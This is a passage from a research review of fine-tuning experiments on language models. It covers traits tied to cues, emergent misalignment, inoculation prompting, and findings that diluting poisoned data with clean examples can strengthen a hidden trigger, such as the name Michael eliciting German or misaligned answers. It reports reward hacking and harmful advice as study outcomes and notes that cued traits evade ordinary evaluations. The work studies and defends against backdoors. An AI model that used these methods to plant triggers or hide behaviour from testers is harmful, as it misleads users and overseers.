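For comparison, models trained on the medical data without the tags gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. Adding the tags removed almost all misalignment from ordinary prompts, even though the training data contained no clean examples. The tags were much less effective at containing misalignment in finance. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return come up in so many subjects that harmful financial advice is hard for a model to keep separate.

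The models also gave misaligned answers when the cue was reworded. In one test with Qwen, the original instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers, and two rewordings produced 11.2% and 10.0%. Another version of Qwen learned to begin its harmful answers with "it looks like a duck". An instruction to begin with "it quacks like a duck" produced misaligned answers at least as often as the trained phrase did (23.8% compared with 17.5%).

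Saxena also added different amounts of clean medical data to the Qwen training set. The paper lists these amounts as percentages, which seem to be the share of a set of 423 clean examples that was added to the 1,247 harmful ones. The second column gives the approximate trait-bearing share of the training data under that interpretation.

| Clean data used | Trait-bearing share | Without the cue | With the cue |
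|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 97% | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 94% | 0.2% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 85% | 0.5% | 19.2% |
| 100% | 75% | 0.5% | 18.5% |

Saxena concludes that mixing in clean data plays no role in creating the boundary. The table is too limited to support such a broad claim. It covers one model and one subject, and the trait-bearing share never falls below 75%. Each rate comes from 400 answers, so the rates without the cue represent at most two misaligned answers, and clean data could hardly have improved on them. The cued rate falls by 4.3 points from top to bottom, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points, so the decline could be chance. (In some other experiments, adding clean examples made a cued trait stronger.)

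Clean data seems to have helped in finance, where there was more room for improvement. With the 20% setting, misalignment without the cue fell from 16.25% to 2.50% in Qwen, from 13.75% to 6.25% in Llama and from 6.25% to zero in Gemma. A passage in the appendix says the finance rates stayed between 6.25% and 16.25% even with clean data, which contradicts the rates plotted beside it. All the finance and sports rates are multiples of 1.25 points, as if they came from 80 answers instead of 400. If so, misaligned answers across the three finance models fell from 29 to 7 out of 240, which is still a clear drop.

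The tags are also an unusually strong cue. They change the form of the answer as well as the prompt, so once a model has written the opening tag, it is continuing from the same text that began every harmful answer in training. An interest in food adds no such marker to the answer. In Mai and Kaczér's experiment, where the only cue was the subject, models trained without clean data misbehaved about twice as often with the cue as without it. Models trained with clean examples misbehaved 10 to 14 times as often with the cue. A model can therefore learn a boundary without clean data, but clean data can make the boundary much sharper when the cue is less conspicuous.

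### Regular patterns and apparent remedies

Saxena's medical results are consistent with an objection that Riché and Warncke (2026) raise in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They argue that any regular pattern in the training data, even one unrelated to the behaviour being learned, can make that behaviour depend on the pattern. They call this conditionalization. If the test prompts lack the pattern, the trait will look weaker, and researchers may attribute this to the remedy they were testing.

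Riché and Warncke tested this by putting irrelevant text in front of training examples. One system prompt described the model as Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York. Such prompts moderately reduced broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice, insecure code or reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In the reward-hacking experiment, a smaller change also reduced misalignment substantially. The researchers trained a model with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, although nothing in the training was meant to reduce misalignment.

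The effect did not appear in every experiment. When models were trained to answer in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts did not suppress the traits and sometimes helped them spread. Results on a programming benchmark were inconclusive, and each data point came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke say that earlier findings on emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting are still broadly right, but that conditionalization may explain part of the measured effects.

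The same objection applies to mixing ratios. Trait-bearing examples often share a format, a system prompt or a typical length that the general questions in a leakage test usually lack. Some of the apparent benefit of clean examples could therefore come from differences between the training prompts and the test prompts.

But that distance can't explain all of the benefit. Mai and Kaczér used the same trait-bearing examples and test questions before and after adding 1,080 clean examples, and the security model's misalignment rate on ordinary questions still fell from 36.0% to 1.9%. The clean examples must have caused most of that drop. Conditionalization better explains why the rate with the cue was already higher, at 63.4%, before any clean data was added.

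Clean examples also have regular patterns, and a model may learn to behave well only when those patterns are present. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this with a training set with 5% clean examples. Putting all the clean examples under one standard system prompt reduced average leakage, but giving them a variety of prompts reduced it further. For the poetic-style trait, the single prompt left more leakage than having no separate prompt for the clean examples.

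It can be hard to guess which pattern a model has picked up. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 clean examples, under the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never said they were Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they said so in nearly all their answers. They also said so in a substantial share of answers under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With another inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases had this effect. A tester who tried a few plausible cues could easily have missed the ones that worked.

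### Near misses from harmless training data

All of these experiments involve harmful traits or strange personas. The closest evidence for ordinary preferences comes from *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026). The paper trained four small models on advice that was appropriate in its own setting, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, or keeping research data so that others can repeat a study. It then tested them on similar-looking situations in which the same advice would be wrong, such as choosing job candidates by sex or keeping app users' personal data.

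After training on the animal-breeding examples, the models gave misaligned answers to between 29.2% and 51.1% of questions about gender equality, compared with at most 3.4% before. For questions about privacy, the rate rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no model's rate exceeded 2.0%.

The training set here had no clean examples, so they cannot explain the low score on general questions. The score was low because the trait spread to neighbouring subjects but not to distant ones. Bakman and colleagues reliably reduced the leakage by adding appropriate answers from the affected subject to the privacy set. Adding general safety examples did not reliably reduce it, even with four clean examples for every trait-bearing one.

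The test questions were deliberately similar to the training data, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. Shared wording explains part of the leakage, since it fell when the researchers paraphrased the privacy questions. But even after they removed the words that contributed most, leakage remained well above the original models' rates.

The same thing could happen with a preference for Italian food. Szablewski and colleagues measured low leakage on general questions, which doesn't rule this out.

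### Interpreting a low leakage rate

A low rate on ordinary prompts still means that people whose questions resemble the test set will rarely see the trait. Cutting misalignment from about a third of general answers to a few per cent is a real improvement for a developer, even if a cue can bring some of it back.

The score is much less informative about rare prompts. Suppose the trait appears in 25% of answers to prompts that contain a cue, and one prompt in 500 contains it. A test with 1,000 random prompts will include about two of these and will probably detect no leakage from them. A service that answers a million prompts a day, with the cue equally rare, would show the trait about 500 times. Adding more random prompts to the test helps only slowly, whereas a test of 100 prompts written to contain the cue would show the trait about 25 times.

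Someone who plants a trait on purpose knows the training data and can write prompts that resemble it, including unrelated questions paired with the system prompt from training. This is harder for a developer who doesn't know which examples in a large dataset carry a trait. As Mai and Kaczér point out about their own tests, finding no misalignment under a chosen set of cues doesn't rule out that some other cue would trigger it.

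## When added clean examples strengthen a trait tied to a cue

In nearly all the experiments so far, the trait-bearing examples taught the trait on their own, and the clean examples then weakened it, narrowed it or made no difference. Clarke and colleagues found cases where the trait-bearing examples alone taught a model almost nothing, and the trait appeared only after they added clean ones. The target rate then rose steeply while the leakage rate stayed near zero. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

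### German answers for a user named Michael

To make the trait-bearing examples in the main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to respond only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. For the clean examples, the same model continued lists without the German instruction, half for users with ten other names and half for users who gave no name. A filter kept only lists of five to ten integers and rejected numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 88, so the training data contained no German. The student was another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA for ten passes.

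A student trained on 5,000 trait-bearing lists never answered in German, even when the user was called Michael. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. For every other kind of prompt, including names that never appeared in training, the rate stayed at 0%. Anyone who tested the 5,000 lists by fine-tuning a model on them alone would have judged them harmless.

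The researchers also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the trait-bearing share. The German rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were trait-bearing, and 0% again when all were trait-bearing. In a second set of runs with newly generated data, the rate peaked at 46.0%, at a share of 35%. The rise and fall therefore seem reliable, but the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

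The longer training that comes with 100,000 extra lists doesn't explain the first result, because training on the 5,000 trait-bearing lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0% German answers. More trait-bearing data couldn't replace the clean lists either. Training on 100,000 trait-bearing lists and no clean ones, for about as many steps, never gave more than 4.0% German answers in any run, and those were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael.

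The cue was essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings, including some that had exceeded 90% with the names. This helps reconcile the result with earlier work on subliminal learning, where clean data weakened the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), for example, planted preferences for four animals using 10,000 number lists each and no cue, then replaced some of the lists with neutral ones. The student's preference shifted more when more of the biased lists remained, whether the neutral lists came from a random number generator or an unbiased model. Without a cue, the neutral lists are different answers to the same kind of prompt.

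One student can learn several cues at once. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 lists for each of five languages, with 30,000 clean lists shared among them. When the names suited the languages, such as Wilhelm for German and Pierre for French, the student answered each name only in its own language, although the Swahili answers were repetitive text. With common American names such as Kevin and Nancy, it learned only the German and French cues. The model's existing associations evidently helped, so a name unrelated to the trait was probably a harder cue to learn.

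### Owls, old bird names, reward hacking and digits

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in four other experiments. The table gives the target rate for prompts that contain the cue. The owl figures are the rise in percentage points since before training, minus the rise for other names.

| Experiment | Cue | Trait | Trait-bearing examples only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
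| Number lists | The name Michael | Names the owl as favourite animal | +0.4 points | +49.8 points |
| Archaic bird names | The name Michael | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | An inoculation prompt | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | A white patch | Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The owl experiment is the closest of these to a preference for Italian food. It used 10,000 trait-bearing lists, and the preference grew with each addition of clean data, by 17.9 points with 15,000 clean lists, 37.1 with 45,000 and 49.8 with 100,000. The student only had to name its favourite animal in one word, so the result doesn't show whether it would bring up owls in a longer conversation.

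In the bird experiment, the 600 trait-bearing examples were requests from Michael to name a bird, answered with names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. In the 20,000 clean examples, users called James and Alice made the same request and got names from the book that are still in use. No teacher model wrote any of these answers, so the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it gave similar results to Qwen, reaching 77.3% in the mixture.

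These rates are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. In a hand check of 220 Gemma answers that the judge had counted, the main rater found a coherent 19th-century persona in 55.5%. A stricter rater accepted 27.5% of a smaller sample. If the same proportions hold for the 77.3%, the real rate was between about 20% and 45%. The other answers mostly contained archaic or historical fragments. These also appeared only for Michael, so the training did tie something old-fashioned to the name.

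The control for training length is also weaker here than in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma for the same number of steps on 100 trait-bearing examples instead of 600, with 20,500 clean ones, and got a persona rate of 7.7%. This shows that many steps on mostly clean data are not enough, but not what 600 trait-bearing examples alone would do over the same number of steps.

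The reward-hacking experiment avoids this problem because every training set had 970 examples and every run took the same number of steps. The trait-bearing answers exploited a stated scoring rule. For example, when the assistant was asked to define "genetic algorithm" and told that a higher proportion of technical keywords would score better, it just listed keywords. Each trait-bearing example followed an inoculation prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

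When the student was trained on trait-bearing examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to general questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When trait-bearing examples made up 20% or 27% of the training data, the rate was 15.7%, even though the 20% mixture contained only 194 of them, a fifth as many as the trait-only set. Under the ordinary prompt, the model's rate stayed at 4.5%. The increase is much smaller than in the other experiments, but it involves actual harmful advice. One answer said it was safe to wait after a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery.

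In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on data that included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7. They then tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had appeared in training only without the patch and with correct labels. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the share of patched test digits classified as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. Because the length of training was fixed, adding the clean images reduced the number of times the classifier trained on each trait-bearing image from 38 to about 8.

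The same clean images had a different effect on the digits 0 to 4. Without them, the classifier read 83.5% of these digits as 7 even without a patch. Adding the clean images removed this error on unpatched digits but not on patched ones, much like what Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. The same clean examples can therefore confine a trait to its cue on one kind of input and strengthen it on another.

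### Why clean examples might strengthen a cue

In the trait-bearing lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the student can fit the training data by tying German to either one. If it ties German to the task, it will answer an ordinary question from Michael in English, because the question contains no list. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so the name becomes the better predictor of German.

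Clarke and colleagues describe this with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. The penalty stands for the tendency of fine-tuning to keep a model close to where it started. Let the task be a feature of size $a$ and the cue a feature of size $b$. There are $n$ trait-bearing examples, which have both features and a target of 1, and $m$ clean ones, which have only the task and a target of 0. With weights $w_t$ for the task and $w_c$ for the cue, the regression minimises

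$$n(1-aw_t-bw_c)^2+m(aw_t)^2+\lambda(w_t^2+w_c^2)$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$\big((n+m)a^2+\lambda\big)w_t+nab\,w_c=na$$

$$nab\,w_t+(nb^2+\lambda)w_c=nb$$

Solving these, and multiplying each weight by the size of its feature, gives the predicted amount of the trait when only one of the features is present:

$$\text{cue alone}=\frac{nb^2(ma^2+\lambda)}{D},\qquad \text{task alone}=\frac{na^2\lambda}{D}$$

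$$D=\big((n+m)a^2+\lambda\big)(nb^2+\lambda)-n^2a^2b^2$$

The cue-alone figure is the one that matters for chat, because a question from Michael has the cue but not the task.

This illustration uses invented numbers, with $a=3$, $b=1$, $\lambda=10$ and 100 examples in total. The task is the larger feature because it includes every word of the request and the format of the answer, while the cue is a single name.

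| Trait-bearing share | Cue alone | Task alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

With no clean examples, the regression fits the training data almost perfectly but attributes nine tenths of the trait to the task, because the task feature is larger and can produce the same output with a smaller weight. Producing the whole trait through the task takes a weight of 1/3 and a penalty of about 1.1, while producing it through the cue takes a weight of 1 and a penalty of 10. Each clean example has the task but a target of 0, so predicting the trait from the task adds error. When clean examples make up 50% of the data, the task's part falls from 0.89 to 0.14, and the cue's part rises by most of that amount.

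The cue weakens again at low shares because there are too few trait-bearing examples to overcome the penalty. However many clean examples there are, the cue-alone figure can't exceed

$$\frac{nb^2}{nb^2+\lambda}$$

For five trait-bearing examples this limit is 0.33. The cue's strength in the 5% mixture is already 0.32, so more clean data would hardly raise it. For 100 trait-bearing examples the limit is 0.91. Keeping all 100 and adding clean ones raises the cue's strength from 0.10 to 0.50 with ten clean examples, 0.83 with 100 and 0.90 with 1,000, so in this version the strength never falls.

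Clarke and colleagues point out a parallel in experiments on animal learning. If a light and a tone always come together before food, a strong association between the light and food limits how strongly an animal associates the tone with food. Showing the light alone, without food, weakens the light's association and allows the tone's association to grow. The clean lists correspond to showing the light alone.

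Clarke and colleagues write the formula more generally, allowing for clean examples that resemble the trait-bearing ones only partly. With $k_t=\lambda/a^2$ and $k_c=\lambda/b^2$, the strength of the cue alone is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{k_c}{n}+\dfrac{k_c}{k_t+qm}}$$

$q$ runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for the same prompts without the cue. At $q=1$ this is the cue-alone expression above. At $q=0$ the number of clean examples drops out, so unrelated data neither strengthens nor weakens the cue. The constants $k_t$ and $k_c$ are in units of examples. The penalty has the same effect as adding $k_t$ examples with only the task and $k_c$ with only the cue, none of them showing the trait. If no example has a cue, the trait can attach only to the task, which matches the runs without names.

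### Evidence for and against the regression account

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some support by tracing subliminal learning to a single direction in a model's internal activity. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher model wrote its data, the student model learned almost none of the trait. Steering an uninstructed model along the same direction was enough to produce data that passed the trait on.

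Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved two students along the corresponding direction for German. For scale, instructing the original model to speak German changed its internal activity by 736 units. A student trained only on 100,000 trait-bearing lists moved 100 units towards German when Michael was named and 51 when someone else was. A student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones moved 600 units for Michael and only about 30 for others. This roughly matches their expectation that training without clean data would cause a shift everywhere, too small to show in the answers, and that adding clean data would cause a large shift only when the cue was present. But the first student's shift was already about twice as large for Michael, so it had tied some of the trait to the name. The main measurements also cover only one student of each kind.

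The predicted position of the peak fits less well. At a fixed total, the formula puts it at a share of about $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 50% when the clean examples match the trait-bearing ones perfectly ($q=1$). A peak at 30%, as in the German experiment, implies $q\approx0.18$. In the bird experiment, Qwen's persona rate was highest at shares between 2% and 15%, and even a peak at 15% would need a $q$ of about 0.03. Such a low value is hard to believe, because the clean examples contained the same requests and took their answers from the same book. The regression seems to get the shape of the curve right for a plausible reason, but it doesn't locate the peak accurately enough to be used for choosing a mixing ratio.

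It also predicts that increasing both kinds of data can only strengthen the trait, and one experiment contradicts this. Clarke and colleagues trained a teacher to be misaligned only when the user was called Michael, then trained students on its number lists. A student trained on 4,743 trait-bearing and 95,257 clean lists was misaligned in 70% of its answers to Michael. With 150,000 of each, the rate was 26%.

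The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into weight updates, also matters. The main experiments used AdamW, which adjusts the size of each weight's update based on its recent gradients. With plain gradient descent, Gemma never answered Michael in German at any of three learning rates, whereas with AdamW it did so 88% to 98% of the time after training on the same mixture. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent produced a weak persona that was about as common for other names (10.1%) as for Michael (8.8%). The runs with plain gradient descent may simply have trained too little, but the regression doesn't include the optimizer, so it can't test this.

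### How many trait-bearing examples it takes

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen needed about 500 trait-bearing lists to learn the German trait. It never answered in German after training on 400, but did so 18.0% of the time after 500, 32.7% after 650 and 70.0% after 1,500. The limit in the regression explains why some minimum should exist, but not why the minimum depended on batch size. With 500 trait-bearing lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64, all nine runs stayed at 0%. With batches of 128, one of three runs showed the trait at some point, and with batches of 256 all three did.

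The trait first appeared when an average batch contained about one trait-bearing list. Adding enough clean lists to push the average below one can weaken the trait. With 500 trait-bearing lists and batches of 128, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The trait can still appear below one per batch, though. With 1,500 trait-bearing lists and 400,000 clean ones, an average batch held only half a trait-bearing list, and every run still reached at least 42%.

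Enough trait-bearing examples can also make the clean ones unnecessary. Gemma learned nothing from 15,000 trait-bearing lists alone, even after fifty training passes. When trained on more lists for the usual ten passes, still without clean data, it began to answer Michael in German.

| Trait-bearing lists, no clean data | German answers to Michael at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0% |
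| 30,000 | 4.7% |
| 50,000 | 10% to 30% |
| 75,000 | 32% to 68% |
| 100,000 | 54% to 84% |
| 200,000 | 100% |

Other names still got no German answers in any of these runs. This is a serious problem for the regression, where the cue alone can never exceed $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$ without clean data, or 0.10 in the illustration, however large $n$ becomes. Something in the lists or the training must distinguish the name from the task. One clue is that the result depends on when the name enters the data, though Clarke and colleagues offer no explanation for this. When they added Michael's name to the prompts after the teacher had written its lists, Qwen learned the trait from 30,000 examples without clean data, at rates of 28% to 70%.

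Clean data mainly reduced the number of trait-bearing examples Gemma needed. With 97,500 clean lists, 2,500 trait-bearing lists produced a rate of 92% in a single run, while 50,000 trait-bearing lists alone produced at most 30%. For Qwen, however, even 100,000 trait-bearing lists were too few without clean data.

### Mixing in unrelated chat

General chat did not have the same effect as clean lists in the German experiment. When the researchers mixed 10,000 trait-bearing lists with 20,000 clean lists, Qwen answered Michael in German 33.6% of the time. When they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the rate was 0%. It was also 0% with 40,000 such instructions.

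Replacing only half of the clean lists weakened the trait without removing it. The rate was 28.4% when the original model answered the Alpaca instructions and 10.4% when the answers came from the dataset. Both mixtures contained 10,000 clean lists, so the source of the chat answers seems to matter, although the regression treats all unrelated data as having no effect. Perhaps answers in a different style move the student further from the original model, and subliminal learning is sensitive to that. The difference is probably real but poorly measured, because each mixture had only five runs and the rates ranged from 16% to 52% with the original model's answers and from 2% to 18% with the dataset's.

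The reward-hacking experiment depended less on matching the clean examples to the trait-bearing ones. With Alpaca in place of the matched clean answers, 9.7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 6.7% for trait-bearing examples alone and 15.7% for the matched mixture. The trait-bearing tasks were short and varied, such as writing a poem or a function, so ordinary instructions like Alpaca's are much closer to them than to a list of numbers.

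For an Italian-food model, this suggests that 100,000 general chats would be unlikely to strengthen the preference in this way, while clean requests in the same format might. Unlike the cue for the German trait, the cue for this preference is a subject that runs through the whole prompt. That makes $b$ large in the regression, and a large cue gets much of the trait from the start. Clean examples are more likely to strengthen the trait when the cue is slight, for example when a developer wants the preference to appear only for one named user.

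All this evidence comes from small models and purpose-built datasets, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues note in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026). They have not tested the effect in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of larger models.

### Why Saxena's cued rate did not rise

Saxena's medical experiment seems to meet the conditions for this effect, since the harmful examples had a cue and the clean ones covered the same subject without it. But the cued rate fell from 22.8% to 18.5% as clean data was added.

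The most likely reason is that the harmful examples already taught the trait on their own. Without clean data, the three models' cued rates were 12.2% to 22.8%, about the same as those of models trained on the medical data with no cue. Clean data can bring out a trait that has become attached to the task and doesn't show in ordinary questions, but here there was little sign that any of the trait was still hidden. Clarke and colleagues saw the same thing with risky financial advice. Under an inoculation prompt, as few as 200 trait-bearing examples produced misalignment rates of at least 44% without clean data, and they found no homeopathic learning with that dataset.

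Saxena's tags were also a much more prominent cue than a name. If the cue in the illustration is three times as large as the task instead of a third as large ($b=9$), the cue alone produces 0.90 of the trait with no clean examples. Adding 33 clean examples to 100 trait-bearing ones, about the highest proportion Saxena used, raises this to 0.99. With the original, fainter cue, the same addition would raise it from 0.10 to about 0.72.

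The range of ratios may also have been too narrow, since Saxena's trait-bearing share never fell below about 75%. For a faint cue, the regression predicts a large effect in that range, but Clarke and colleagues found a smaller one in their experiments. In their bird-name runs with a fixed total number of examples, the persona rate stayed at or below 4.9% when at least 60% of the examples were trait-bearing.

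## Which clean examples confine a trait

Two training sets with the same mixing ratio can teach a model different rules for when to show the trait, depending on which rules their clean examples contradict. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the number of clean examples fixed and vary their content or the prompts paired with them.

### Medical questions that differ only in the patient

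A counterfactual example is a contrastive clean example that changes the cue and as little else as possible. Wang and colleagues used such examples when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, choose aggressive treatment if the patient was young, and choose a low dose if the patient was Asian. For each of these three biases, they generated 1,500 multiple-choice questions with the patient feature and 500 without it. The training answer was the biased option when the feature was present and the clinically correct option when it was absent.

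Wang and colleagues also made the biased option medically correct in half of the trait-bearing questions. If it were always correct, the model could fit the data by choosing the medically correct answer and never learn the bias. If it were always wrong, the model would lose too much medical accuracy. The biased option was correct in about 10% of the counterfactual questions for the arthritis bias, 25% for the age bias and 33% for the dosing bias, roughly as in the test questions. If it were never correct in those questions, a model might learn never to diagnose arthritis in men, which would be a new bias.

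The table shows how often models gave the biased answer on test questions with and without the patient feature. The rates for trained models are averages over all the settings in one series of runs with preference pairs, including settings that worked badly.

| Bias | Before training, with / without the feature | After training, with / without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 4.4% / 2.4% | 85.7% / 2.3% |
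| Young, aggressive treatment | 29.6% / 22.8% | 62.7% / 33.7% |
| Asian, low dose | 25.6% / 24.4% | 64.7% / 26.0% |

The arthritis and dosing biases stayed almost entirely with the intended patients. The age bias spread more to other patients, with the rate rising by 33 points for young patients and by 11 for the others. This may be because a single word usually gives a patient's sex, whereas "young" meant the ages 19, 23 and 28, and a model has to infer the age cutoff from examples. Each test set had only 50 questions, so small differences between these rates mean little.

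Wang and colleagues report that adding the counterfactual examples helped the models tie the bias to the patient feature, but they observed this during development and give no measured comparison. Lamerton and Roger found that selectivity for the right situation fell from 98.5% to 78.0% without near misses.

Every training example was also a medical question, so none of them taught the model how to treat a woman who asks about something else. The low rates without the feature can't show whether the trait appears there, because they come from medical questions with the patient feature removed.

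### Stratified inoculation prompting

Dymkiewicz and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by keeping the examples the same and changing the prompts around them. Their six setups each paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters. Ordinary inoculation puts the inoculation prompt in front of every example, including any clean ones, so the training data never pairs an ordinary prompt with an ordinary answer.

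Stratified inoculation prompting, their alternative, works as follows for a training run of about 5,000 positions:

1. The developer picks out a small set of examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait. In the main experiments this was 5% of the total, or 250 examples.
2. The developer repeats these until they fill 25% of the training positions, so the model sees each one five times.
3. Each copy gets a system prompt that doesn't ask for the unwanted trait. A quarter of these prompts are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant." Another quarter are irrelevant statements, for example about how long honey keeps. A third group asks for the opposite behaviour, such as careful financial guidance, and the last quotes the inoculation prompt and tells the model to disobey it.
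4. All other examples, including doubtful ones, keep the inoculation prompt.

Under the standard "helpful assistant" prompt, the unwanted trait had an average score of 14.5 out of 100 before training. Plain fine-tuning on a set with 5% clean examples raised it to 81.0, and ordinary inoculation on the same set raised it to 47.2. Stratified inoculation raised it to 17.0, close to the 15.8 of a model trained entirely on clean answers. The wanted trait averaged 83.5 with stratified inoculation, up from 77.0 with ordinary inoculation, although technical vocabulary in financial answers fell by about eight points.

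On a wider range of prompts, stratified inoculation still left more leakage than training on clean answers alone. Across six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the trait, leakage averaged 52.9 with ordinary inoculation, 22.4 with stratified inoculation and 15.8 with clean answers only. The gap between the last two was widest for harmful financial advice, at 28.6 compared with 3.9. In all three harmful-advice setups, leakage was highest on prompts structured like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice."

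The improvement extended to questions outside the training subject. In the harmful-advice setups, an average of 56.6% of coherent answers to general questions were harmful after plain fine-tuning, 22.9% after ordinary inoculation and 8.4% after stratified inoculation. The rate before training was 4.8%.

### Prompt variety and repetition

Stratified inoculation changes both the prompts on the clean examples and how many times each one appears in training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained versions in which each clean example appeared only once and only the prompt varied. The table gives leakage scores for these versions and, in the last column, for the full method.

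| Unwanted trait | Inoculation prompt on clean examples | One neutral prompt | Varied prompts | Varied prompts, examples repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Capital letters | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 14.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 | 31.6 |
| Financial advice | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 28.6 |
| Medical advice | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 29.7 |
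| Average | 53.2 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 22.4 |

Removing the inoculation prompt from the clean examples lowered average leakage by about 10 points. Varying their prompts then lowered it by another 8, and repeating the examples lowered it by a further 12. These amounts might differ if the changes were made in another order. The repeated examples also replaced about a fifth of the trait-bearing ones, but the model still saw 3,750 of those, so this probably explains little of the 12-point drop.

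The averages combine traits with very different results. Variety mattered most for capital letters, where one neutral prompt barely reduced leakage and varied prompts cut it by two thirds. For medical advice, variety made no clear difference and repetition halved the leakage. I can't see a pattern in the traits that would have predicted this, so a developer would have to try both.

Repeating the clean examples reduced leakage and strengthened the wanted trait even when Dymkiewicz and colleagues left the inoculation prompt on all of them, though both effects were smaller than with varied prompts.

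They then compared repeated examples with new ones. They measured leakage on a scale where 0 is the original model and 100 is a model trained only on trait-bearing answers without inoculation. Showing 250 clean examples five times each gave leakage 1.8 points lower than showing 1,250 different examples once, and within a point of the result for 2,500 different examples, though that larger set preserved slightly more of the wanted trait. The variety of prompts and the number of showings seem to matter more for suppressing the unwanted trait than the number of distinct clean answers.

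An even smaller set of 50 clean examples, or 1% of the total, also worked if repeated often enough. Repeating them to fill half of the training positions lowered leakage by 25.2 points compared with showing them once. Filling half of the positions instead of a quarter brought no further benefit, and with the 250-example set it raised leakage by 2.3 points.

Repeating clean examples too many times can garble a model's answers. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models on the 250 clean examples alone, about 20 times each. These models leaked less than the stratified models and kept 91% of the wanted trait, compared with 97% for the stratified models. But in the financial setup, nearly half of their answers were too garbled to score.

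### Near misses and the width of the cue

Two of the four groups of prompts were more useful than the others. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced the direct instructions to disobey the inoculation prompt with more prompts from the other groups, leakage rose by 2.0 points. Replacing the requests for the opposite behaviour raised it by 1.5 points, while replacing the neutral prompts or the irrelevant statements had no clear effect. The two more useful groups resembled the inoculation prompt in subject or wording. Near misses like these would be expected to help more, although the effects are small.

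In one experiment from the earlier post, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used closer near misses. Some of their clean examples paired a rephrasing of the inoculation prompt, which still requested the trait, with an answer that lacked it. After this training, rephrasings the model had not seen elicited much less of the trait, but the exact inoculation prompt still elicited it about as well as before.

Whether such a narrow cue is desirable depends on the purpose. After stratified inoculation, the model trained on French and capitals scored 90.6 for capitals under the exact inoculation prompt but only 14.0 under other requests for capital letters. This is useful for confining a harmful trait, but not for a user who just wants a heading in capitals. The developer of an Italian-food model probably also wants the preference to appear under any reasonable wording of "what should I eat?"

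Near misses also protect mainly against the kinds of mistakes they include. In another version, Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the inoculation prompt on trait-bearing examples and gave some clean examples wrong passwords. Even the most effective of twelve wrong or altered passwords brought out much less of the trait than the correct one. But when Africa and Holmes (2026) tried this method on other models in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, variants of the password did bring out the unwanted behaviour.

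### Keeping the wanted trait

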